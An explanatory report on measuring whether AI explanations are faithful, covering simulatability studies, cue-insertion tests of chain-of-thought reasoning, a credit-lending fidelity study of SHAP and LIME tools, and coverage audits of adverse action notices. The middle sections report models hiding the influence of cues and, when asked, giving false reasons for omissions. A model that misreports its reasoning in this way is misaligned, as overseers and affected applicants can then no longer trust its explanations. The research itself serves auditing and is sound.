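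When the results differ, the lender should find out why. If the notices pass the main test but fail a test of another claim, the model may contain interactions like the one between history and utilisation. The lender can keep its main test, provided it doesn't use the notices to support the other claim. But if the notices pass or fail the same test depending on which just-approved applicants supply the reference values, the measurement is unreliable. The lender should then use more reference applicants, or describe the comparison group more precisely, before it relies on the pass rate.

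## Testing the explanations that language models write about themselves

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. The model rejects one and writes that the applicant has too little experience managing people. This explanation doesn't score each feature, so a tester can't compare scores with changes in the output, as the infidelity metric does. It also doesn't clearly identify a set of features. "Experience" could mean years, job titles or team size, so the tester would have to guess what to remove from the application.

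If the model gives its decision before its explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the decision and may only be a plausible justification for it. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, but it may still leave out whatever mattered most. The employer may therefore have to test both the reasoning and the explanation that goes to the applicant.

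Researchers test these explanations in two main ways. They check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions, or they insert something into the input that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on other inputs. To measure it, the tester shows an observer the rejected application, the model's decision and a second application that differs in one or two respects, such as three more years as a manager. The observer, who may be a person or another language model, predicts the decision on the second application, then predicts it again after reading the explanation. The tester runs the model on the second application to see which predictions were right. The score is the gain in accuracy over many pairs of applications.

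The prediction without the explanation is needed because an observer may guess well anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also adjust for how much room there was to improve:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative score means that they made the observers less accurate. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the observers' accuracy rose from 70.4 to 81.2 percent, which is 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, or a normalised gain of 36.5 percent.

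Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including some of the leading models of early 2026. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions. Three datasets were medical, and the others covered employees leaving their jobs, incomes, responses to a bank's marketing, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset. Except in the moral dilemmas, the second question in each pair described another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers.

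Explanations from all 18 models helped observers make better predictions. The table shows seven of the models, with all figures in percent. The last column gives the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
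|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest Qwen model had the lowest gain of the 18 models, but Gemma 3 4B had the highest, so size seems to matter only up to a modest level. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

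The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. Across all models, it was 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions and only 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where some explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent there. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men, although its explanation implied that it would drive on again.

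The "highly misleading" figures probably overstate the harm, because they include cases the observers might have got wrong without the explanation. They still help identify where explanations are more likely to mislead. On the breast cancer questions, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. On the income questions, differences in race, sex or age had almost no such effect, so the explanations didn't seem to be leaving out a reliance on those features in particular.

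### Whether the model's own explanation is special

An explanation might help an observer only because it contains sensible remarks about the task. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, with a normalised gain of 35.9 percent from their own explanations and 31.7 percent from the substitutes. It was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, with gains of 35.0 and 33.2 percent.

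Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma 3 models have no separate reasoning, so their advantage can't come from rereading it. But explanations from a different model produced about nine-tenths of the gain in observers' predictions. Two models that give the same answer may well use similar criteria, which would explain some of this. Some of the gain may also come from correcting observers' tendency to expect the model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20 percent of the time with one.

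A positive gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes this model. An employer that runs the test should also include explanations from another model and measure how much better the tested model's own explanations do.

### How the observer and the related questions affect the score

Stronger observers gain less from explanations. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0 to 76.9 percent when it read them, while Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 79.4 to 84.2. The difference remains after adjusting for the room to improve, with normalised gains of 34 percent for Qwen3-32B and 23 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, so gains measured with different observers shouldn't be compared directly. The ranking of models may still carry over, because the five observers largely agreed on which models had the more helpful explanations, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

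The measured gain also depends on what the observer knows at the start. In the main experiment, the observers always saw the model's original answer. When Mayne and colleagues instead started with observers who had seen neither the answer nor the explanation, the smallest Qwen model went from the lowest gain in its family to the highest. That model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so an observer could learn a lot from one answer without any explanation.

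The second question should be close to the first, but not too close. When Mayne and colleagues let the records differ in up to three or five features, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell. A distant question may also test the wrong thing. In an example they take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which a faithful explanation of the first answer had no reason to mention. But changing only one feature can't show whether the explanation captures interactions between features. Inserting random words can produce nonsensical cases. Using real records avoids this, and a lender or employer already has plenty of them.

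No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew each model's most likely answers would reach a normalised gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' explanations, the gains were only 35.6 and 34.9 percent, so most of the shortfall from 100 percent has another cause.

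### Inserting a cue and looking for an admission

Simulatability measures how helpful explanations are on average, but a tester who suspects a particular influence can insert it deliberately and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of cue on models that reason before answering. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

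Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

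With 498 questions and six cues, this produced 10,276 switched answers. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of them, and the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied about as much by cue as by model. The rate was 79.4 percent when the cue claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion, and 35.5 percent when the cue claimed that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation.

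These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. For the figures above, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. Young's other method accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to three other language models. It gave 82.6 percent overall. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3 percent, compared with 53.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged. Reasoning can easily mention a professor without acknowledging that the professor's view decided the answer. Differences in judging may also help explain why Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's. Young also used more explicit cues and may have tested a later version of the model.

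Another of Young's results matters more for an organisation that sends explanations to applicants. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning passages but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. An employer could see an improper influence discussed in the reasoning and wrongly assume that the applicant's letter mentions it too.

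### Cues in documents and tool results

A screening model is more likely to retrieve an email in which a manager makes a preference clear than a note from a Stanford professor. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested cues like the manager's email on 15 recent models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

In one scenario from Gema and colleagues, the question concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as messages or browsing history, from which the model must infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool that the model has supposedly called. When an answer matches the user's preference, the researchers check whether the reasoning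 records a decision to tailor the answer to that preference, rather than just mentioning it.

All 15 models recorded this decision in their reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the user and tool cases ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The raw material was clear enough to understand, since all 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the correct preference more than 80 percent of the time.

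Telling the models to attribute information to its source was not a reliable remedy. Gema and colleagues measured how often the models followed a preference in their answers without mentioning it in their reasoning. The instruction narrowed the difference in this rate between preferences from tools and preferences from users on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models left out more of the preferences from users.

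Some answers counted as following a preference may have matched it by chance, since each issue had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without a cue, but a model with a slight leaning could still match half the preferences. Even so, an employer that tests only cues typed into the prompt will probably overestimate how often the model's reasoning mentions a document's influence.

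Results for one kind of cue may not hold for another. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest rate in Young's test, at 84.9 percent, but in the tests by Gema and colleagues it often followed preferences and seldom recorded the decision to do so. Cue tests also produce no evidence when the model ignores the cue. Mayne and colleagues expect this to happen more often as models improve, which is one reason they prefer simulatability. For now, many models are still susceptible, and Young's cues changed between 20 and 45 percent of answers, depending on the model.

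### Omissions and falsehoods

An explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests do not distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A model's computation involves many factors at once, and a short text has to leave some out. The paper offers three kinds of evidence, mostly from small models.

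They first took reasoning that had failed a cue test and replaced it with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one, so the reasoning must have contributed to those answers. They also gave each model the question without the cue, along with the reasoning it had written when the cue was present. That reasoning made the cue's answer more likely even though it never mentioned the cue. Finally, they asked each question many times. Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, though two Llama models stayed below 50 percent. For cues hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

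The first two results show that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it described the influences correctly. Suppose the screening model reads an email in which a manager asks for younger candidates. It then writes a paragraph that exaggerates the gaps in an older applicant's experience, and rejects the applicant based on that paragraph. Deleting the paragraph might well change the decision, but an applicant who reads it learns nothing about the email. The third result offers little reassurance to an applicant who receives only one explanation.

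Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions did so poorly. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they used texts without any words from the cue to repeat the first test and another that makes a model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning.

Asking a model why its answer changed is a more direct way to distinguish an omission from a falsehood. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted the cue in the model's reasoning instead of the question. When asked to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, for example, models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning that told the model to avoid Einstein, with either a mild justification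 or an outrageous one about hating humans. Einstein, or the equivalent item in other lists, now appeared in only 7 to 44 percent of lists, depending on the model and the justification. The researchers then asked the model why it had left him out.

The table shows how often the models gave the planted reason.

| Model | Mild justification | Outrageous justification |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
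| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

In the other cases, the models typically gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to include a range of scientific fields. These explanations replaced the true reason with a false one rather than just shortening the account. The experiment is artificial, since the models hadn't produced the planted sentence themselves, and it covers only three models. But it shows that lack of space can't explain all the missing cues, because the models had plenty of room to answer a direct question about a single omission.

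The distinction matters less for an adverse action notice, which fails if it omits a principal reason, even if the reasons it gives are true.

### Precision and generality

An explanation can also avoid falsehoods by being vague. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore proposed two measures based on the predictions that people draw from an explanation. Precision is the share of those predictions that are correct. Generality is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation applies to. Generality describes a single explanation, unlike coverage, which counts the decisions that received one.

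*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark that measures precision. It tests language models that explain another model, as a lender's language model does when it turns SHAP values into a notice. The models they explain play Crafter, an open-world game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a question such as why the player made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

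To score an explanation, a language model derives five predictions from it. Each prediction specifies a change to the state of the game and the action the player should then take. The benchmark makes each change, runs the player and counts the correct predictions. The score therefore doesn't depend on the language model's judgment of the explanation, although that model still chooses the tests.

Kim and colleagues used the benchmark to evaluate their method, FAX, which breaks a draft explanation into separate claims, tests doubtful ones by altering the game, and removes those that fail. If a draft says a player acted to find iron, for example, FAX can remove the iron and check whether the player acts differently. FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative and 0.18 when the language model reflected on its draft without running tests. The untested drafts scored 0.17 for precision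 but 0.99 for fluency, so fluency did not indicate accuracy. Checking the claims took about 2.6 times as much text processing as producing an unchecked explanation, and more than half of the predictions still failed.

The game has an advantage over familiar data because it is harder for a language model to guess what the model being explained relies on. Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. A language model with no explanation tools scored 0.78, where chance is 0.5, apparently because it could guess what such a model would rely on. After the researchers retrained the prediction model without its most important feature, the number of prior crimes, the language model's score fell to 0.54. Lending data has the same problem, since a language model can guess that missed payments count against an applicant.

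The benchmark doesn't measure generality. It includes a separate score for informativeness, but that is a language model's rating of how much relevant content the text contains. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a formula for generality itself:

generality = 1 − average similarity between the related questions that the explanation lets an observer predict

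Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with high card balances or a recent missed payment. It rejects an applicant with a medium income, high balances, no missed payments and a short credit history. A vague explanation would be "your overall finances are too weak", while a specific one would be "your card balances are too high, and we would have approved the loan if they were low". The table shows what an observer could predict about five other applications from each explanation.

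| Income | Balances | Missed payment | History | Decision | Prediction from vague explanation | Prediction from specific explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | No | Short | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low | High | Yes | Short | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Medium | Low | No | Long | Approve | None | Approve |
| Medium | Low | Yes | Long | Refuse | None | Approve |
| Low | Low | No | Short | Approve | None | Approve |

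The vague explanation supports predictions only for the first two applications, which are weaker than the original in at least one respect and stronger in none. Both predictions are right, so its precision is 1. The specific explanation supports five predictions, and four are right, so its precision is 0.8. Its prediction for the fourth application is wrong because it doesn't mention that the model also refuses people with missed payments.

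Ranking the explanations by generality reverses their order. If similarity is the share of the four features on which two applications agree, the first two applications have a similarity of 0.75, so the vague explanation has a generality of 0.25. The ten pairs among all five applications have an average similarity of 0.4, so the specific explanation has a generality of 0.6.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may favour explanations that describe a few simple behaviours, because each explanation determines its own tests. They suggest adding the same fixed set of tests for every explanation. In the lending example, an observer with no explanation would expect the first two refusals and could guess at the other three, for an average accuracy of 70 percent. The vague explanation leaves accuracy at 70 percent, while the specific one raises it to 80 percent, a normalised gain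 of one third. A lender therefore gives no credit for vagueness if it chooses the related applications before reading the explanations and counts every one of them.

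## A fidelity test on real credit decisions

A lender can check whether the reasons a tool gives for a refusal do better than reasons picked some other way, even without knowing the true reasons. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, ran such a check with Blattner and Spiess, two economists then at Stanford's business school. They ran the same refused applicants through several commercial and open-source tools and tested the reasons the tools returned (Blattner and Spiess, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools under US consumer lending rules.

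### The applicants, the models and the tools

Blattner and Spiess used one of the three national credit bureaus' files on people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained models to predict serious default within two years of opening a card. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. Two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (a large collection of decision trees), used all 652.

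The researchers simulated the refusals using real files. They counted an applicant as refused if XGBoost predicted a chance of default above 10 percent, and drew 3,000 such applicants at random. The other models may have approved some of them. Because lenders must give principal reasons, and usually give about four, each tool had to name four features behind each refusal.

Nine tools did this, five from companies and four that the researchers set up from open-source software. Four of the nine ranked features by signed SHAP values, so they named the features that raised the predicted risk most. Two ranked them by absolute SHAP values, which ignore whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. The other three used LIME.

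### Two tests without a known answer

The nearest-neighbour test finds another applicant who matches the refused one as closely as possible on the four named features, then checks whether the model refuses that person too. Suppose a tool names card balances, missed payments, recent inquiries and length of credit history. If someone with nearly the same values on all four has a predicted risk of only 5 percent, something else must have mattered in the refusal. Fidelity is therefore higher when the model accepts fewer neighbours. This is a test of retained support, since the named features stay nearly the same while everything else can vary. Because the neighbour is a real person, the model never scores an impossible combination of features.

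The perturbation test checks how much the predicted risk depends on the four named features by changing them and measuring how far the risk falls. It moves each numerical feature by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, within the range found in the data. The main version also flips each yes-or-no feature and changes each categorical feature to a random alternative, so some changes make the application worse. A second version, which skips unfavourable changes, gave similar results.

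Both tests need a baseline. When Blattner and Spiess matched neighbours on four random features, the complex models refused 67 percent of them. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its model also refuses two thirds of the applicants who share the four reasons it gives, even though four features chosen at random would do as well.

Random features are easy to beat in a model with 652 inputs, because most inputs have little effect. Blattner and Spiess ran the perturbation test again on the feature most closely correlated with each named one. Suppose the model relies on how many payments were 90 days late, but the tool names the number that were 60 days late. The tool's choice might easily beat random features, but it would probably lose to the correlated feature.

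### Results for the complex models

The table gives the averages for the complex models. The last column is the share of cases in which changing the named features lowered the predicted risk more than changing their closest correlates did.

| How the four features were chosen | Neighbours accepted | Change in predicted risk | Applicants brought under the threshold | Beat correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
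| Signed SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% | 100% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% | 56% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% | n/a |

The signed SHAP tools clearly identified features that mattered to the models, though this doesn't settle whether Shapley shares should decide what a notice discloses. LIME was only slightly better than chance at finding refused neighbours, and changing the features it named raised the predicted risk on average.

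One likely reason is that LIME's linear formula can't represent interactions between features. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy analysis from the same project, also describes this weakness. The test may also have put LIME at a disadvantage. Each tool's own output determined which direction was favourable, while the researchers used SHAP to set the direction for the random and correlated features. A LIME tool that identified an influential feature but got its direction wrong would do badly on the perturbation test, though not on the nearest-neighbour test.

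The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones, and the choice of method mattered much more than how each company applied it.

The 13 percent figure may understate how often the reasons were right. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far above the threshold, and changing four of 652 features has a limited effect. Even the best tool brought only 15 percent below the threshold. When companies explained models they had built themselves, the figure ranged from 11 to 38 percent.

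### Why the sign matters

On the complex models, the tools that ranked features by absolute SHAP values did worse than those that used signed values. The published averages imply that the models accepted about 19 percent of the applicants' neighbours, and that changing the named features moved about 7 percent of applicants below the threshold.

Suppose SHAP assigns an applicant +9 points of risk for card balances, +6 for missed payments, +4 for recent inquiries and +3 for a short credit history. It also assigns −8 for a clean mortgage record and −7 for low total debt. Ranking by signed value gives the four features that raised the risk. Ranking by absolute value gives card balances, the clean mortgage record, the low debt and missed payments, so half of the stated reasons counted in the applicant's favour. People with clean mortgage records and low debts are more likely to be approved, and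 the applicant has little room to improve on either. The SHAP values are the same in both rankings, so a lender can fix the problem by changing how the software sorts them. One of the two tools that made this mistake was a commercial product.

### Results for the simple models

The tools performed more similarly on the simple models. The logistic regression accepted 9 percent of neighbours for signed SHAP, 18 percent for LIME and 27 percent for random features. LIME did best on the perturbation test, where changing its features brought 16 percent of applicants under the threshold, compared with 9 percent for signed SHAP and 2 percent for random features. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME's linear formula suits this kind of model.

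The absolute SHAP tools also did better here on the nearest-neighbour test, with about 6 percent of neighbours accepted. But changing the features that one of them identified raised the predicted risk by 8 points on average. The tools' ranking on the complex models may therefore not apply to a lender's simple scorecard.

### How the tests treat correlated features

Suppose a model counts mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate features, and each adds 5 points to an applicant's risk. A tool lists only the 60-day count. A neighbour with the same 60-day count probably has similar 30-day and 90-day counts, and so gets most of the same 15 points, which makes the model likely to refuse the neighbour too. The perturbation test improves only the 60-day count, so it removes only 5 of the 15 points.

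The nearest-neighbour test thus measures the combined influence of a named feature and everything that tends to accompany it, while the perturbation test measures only the feature's own influence. This helps explain why the signed SHAP tools had so few accepted neighbours yet brought so few applicants under the threshold. Blattner and Spiess conclude that lenders should interpret a named feature together with its correlates.

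A false reason can pass the nearest-neighbour test if it is closely correlated with the true one. For example, an applicant might be refused because of the age of their car but receive a notice that gives high debt as the reason. If people with high debts also tend to drive old cars, the model will refuse most of the neighbours and the notice will look accurate, though the perturbation test would catch the error.

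Like the perturbation tests described earlier, this one can create impossible credit files. A payment that was 90 days late must also have been 60 days late, but the test can lower the count of 60-day late payments without changing the count of 90-day ones. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids a similar problem by treating card balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block, since utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. A lender could define such blocks before running a perturbation test and change all the features in a block together.

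### Agreement between tools

Tools that passed both tests still often gave different reasons. For the complex models, two signed SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 out of four features, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. For the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 and 1.1. An applicant could therefore get largely different reasons from two tools of similar fidelity.

When the signed SHAP tools disagreed, they often listed closely related features. On the complex models, the features they listed in the same position had an average correlation of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs. LIME's average was only 13.

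Blattner and Spiess also sorted the features into 14 categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency, and counted two features as matching if they were in the same category. The overlap on the complex models rose to 2.25 out of four for signed SHAP and 1.5 for LIME. The increase for LIME calls for caution because the LIME tools had almost no individual features in common and did poorly on both fidelity tests. Broad categories make accidental matches more likely, and the study gives no random baseline for the grouped lists. Matching phrases in two vendors' notices are therefore weak evidence that either notice is right.

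### Paths to approval

In a separate task, companies proposed changes for each refused applicant, preferably no more than four, that would get the applicant approved within a year. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Changes per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
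| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost got 98 percent of applicants approved, but it required an average of 235 changes per applicant, more than anyone could make. For about 35 percent of applicants, the proposed changes shared no features with the four reasons the same company had given for the refusal.

Faithful reasons may therefore do little to help someone who wants to be approved next time. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports similar evidence from data on home equity credit lines. For a logistic regression, 77.3 percent of SHAP explanations and 92.7 percent of LIME explanations, each naming up to four features, included no feature that the applicant could change to get a different decision.

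### What gets lost in the reason codes

Blattner and Spiess tested lists of features, but applicants read reason codes, the stock phrases that lenders translate those features into. They didn't test this step because the credit bureau had masked some feature names and few of the companies offer the translation. The 4 percent figure for signed SHAP therefore doesn't show that a notice based on the same features would be faithful.

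Whether a lender ranks the features before or after grouping them can change the notice. Suppose SHAP assigns +8 points to card utilisation, +7, +6 and +5 to three counts of late payments, and +4 to each of six counts of recent inquiries. If the lender picks the top four features and then translates them into reasons, the notice lists utilisation and late payments. If the lender groups the features first, inquiries rank highest with 24 points, followed by late payments with 18 and utilisation with 8. The first notice therefore omits the largest group, even though the lender ranked the four features correctly.

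Reason codes can also hide interactions between factors. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the project's findings, describes a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. An applicant given "late payments" and "mortgage balance" as separate reasons would not learn that the combination was the problem. But if the notice mentioned the combination, some people might pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

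Blattner and Spiess expect explanations of complex models to lose more information, since the notice has to reduce hundreds of features to about four phrases. They also think grouping related features could make explanations more useful, but they didn't test this. A lender could check this by running both tests on its reason codes. It would match neighbours on all the features behind the four phrases, or change all of those features together, then compare the results with those for four codes drawn at random from its list. Close matches on dozens of features are rare, so the nearest-neighbour test would need a very large pool of applicants.

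### The study's age and later evidence

The study dates from July 2023 and uses credit applications that are more than a decade older. The companies' results are anonymous, and their tools may have changed since. The researchers also spent less time refining their models than a lender would. The study's design is therefore more useful to a lender today than its scores.

There appears to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026, and related work doesn't consistently favour SHAP. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) used a feature-removal test in which LIME scored at least as high as SHAP in almost every comparison. However, for its main XGBoost model, both methods scored about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82, so the test could hardly distinguish a good list of features from a bad one.

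Sudjianto and Burakov show that an explanation can also depend on which approved applicants a refused one is compared with, a choice the FinRegLab study did not examine. In a simulation, they used two comparison groups to explain the same model's refusal of one applicant, who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency was the largest factor. When they used people who had passed despite more similar delinquency histories, and who used 27 percent of their credit on average, the largest factor was revolving credit.

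## What a coverage audit counts

All the fidelity tests described so far check explanations that were given. A lender could pass every one of them even if it sent no explanation letter to a tenth of the people it refused. A coverage audit looks for people who should have received a letter but didn't.

The term has no standard definition, so it can refer to very different checks. A software team may check that its program returns an explanation for every output, while a compliance officer may check that every AI system has an explainability policy. Both could call the result coverage, even though neither check shows that a refused applicant received any reasons. An audit is more useful if it measures coverage at four levels, from the organisation's list of AI systems down to the contents of each letter.

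### Four levels of coverage

system coverage = in-scope systems that have the control / all in-scope systems

decision coverage = decisions with a recorded explanation / decisions that require one

delivery coverage = decisions whose explanation reached the person in time / decisions that require one

content coverage = decisions whose delivered explanation has every required element / decisions that require one

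If an organisation quotes a single figure, it should be delivery coverage, which counts the cases where it produced, recorded and delivered an explanation.

System coverage gives every system equal weight, regardless of how many decisions it makes. Suppose a lender has five AI systems that refuse credit or worsen its terms, and four of them have an explainability control. Its system coverage is 80 percent. Together, those four systems make 30,000 adverse decisions a quarter, while the fifth, which lowers limits on existing credit cards, makes 20,000. Decision coverage is therefore at most 60 percent.

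The next table follows one of the four systems, which refused 10,000 applications for personal loans in a quarter.

| Level | Refusals that pass | Share of all refusals | Share of those that passed the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 8,500 | 85% | 85% |
| Delivery | 8,100 | 81% | 95% |
| Content | 7,300 | 73% | 90% |

The last column helps the lender find where its process fails. But if the lender published only that column, few readers would realise that more than a quarter of refused applicants never got a complete and timely notice. The formulas avoid this by using the same denominator for all three levels.

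A lender usually knows when it sent a letter but not whether the applicant opened it, so the only delivery failures it can count are letters sent after the 30-day limit, returned mail and bounced emails.

Under content coverage, a notice is complete only if it contains every required element. A US notice must include the reasons or an offer to provide them, along with items such as the lender's name and address and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. If each of five required elements is missing from 2 percent of notices, and no notice lacks more than one, then each element is present in 98 percent of notices but only 90 percent of notices are complete. A complete notice can still give false reasons, because content coverage measures only whether the required elements are present.

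### How the denominator decides the result

The 10,000 refusals came from 50,000 applications. The lender's software tries to explain every score, and it recorded explanations for all 40,000 approvals and 8,500 of the refusals. Another 1,400 refusals came through a broker and never entered the decision log. The remaining 100 are in the log but have no explanation because the explanation program crashed.

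| Denominator | Explained | Decision coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 48,500 of 50,000 | 97% |
| Refusals in the decision log | 8,500 of 8,600 | 99% |
| All refusals | 8,500 of 10,000 | 85% |

Only the last figure is relevant under Regulation B. The first includes 40,000 approvals that the lender had no duty to explain. The first kind of figure would be right for a hospital that had promised its doctors an explanation of every risk score.

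The second figure is the most likely to mislead an auditor, because it appears to have the right denominator. An auditor who asks for a list of all refusals will probably get an export from the decision log, and a refusal that never entered the log is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. To find the broker's 1,400 applicants, the auditor needs a record that doesn't depend on the log, such as the applications themselves.

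By law, the denominator can also include cases that the lender's software records as approvals. Under Regulation B, offering a smaller loan than the applicant asked for generally counts as an adverse action if the applicant doesn't accept the offer. Suppose 500 of the 40,000 recorded approvals were such offers, and the lender sent no notices for them. The denominator rises to 10,500, and delivery coverage falls from 81 to 77 percent.

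If a lender's refusal notices offer reasons only on request, the lender owes reasons only to applicants who ask. If 300 of the 10,000 refused applicants ask and 297 get an answer in time, coverage is 99 percent, although 97 percent of refused applicants never saw a reason. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act also depends on a request. For duties like these, the audit should report how many people could have asked as well as how many did.

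### Coverage of a rule

Research on explanation methods uses "coverage" for something else. Anchors, a method that the developers of LIME published in 2018, explains a decision with a rule, such as "if card balances are above $15,000 and there is a missed payment in the past year, the model refuses". It searches for conditions that nearly always lead to the same decision, whatever the values of the other features, and it describes each rule with two numbers:

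precision = share of the inputs meeting the conditions that get the same decision

coverage = share of all inputs that meet the conditions

If 1,500 of the 50,000 applicants meet both conditions and the model refuses 1,440 of them, the rule has a precision of 96 percent and a coverage of 3 percent. Dropping the missed-payment condition might raise coverage to 18 percent, but precision would fall if the model approves many people with high balances who always pay on time.

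Coverage in this sense describes how widely one explanation applies, and it is independent of the coverage that an audit measures. A lender could send each refused applicant a rule that applies to only 3 percent of applications and still have a delivery coverage of 100 percent. When a vendor advertises high coverage, the buyer should ask what the numerator and denominator are.

### What the AI Controls Matrix asks for

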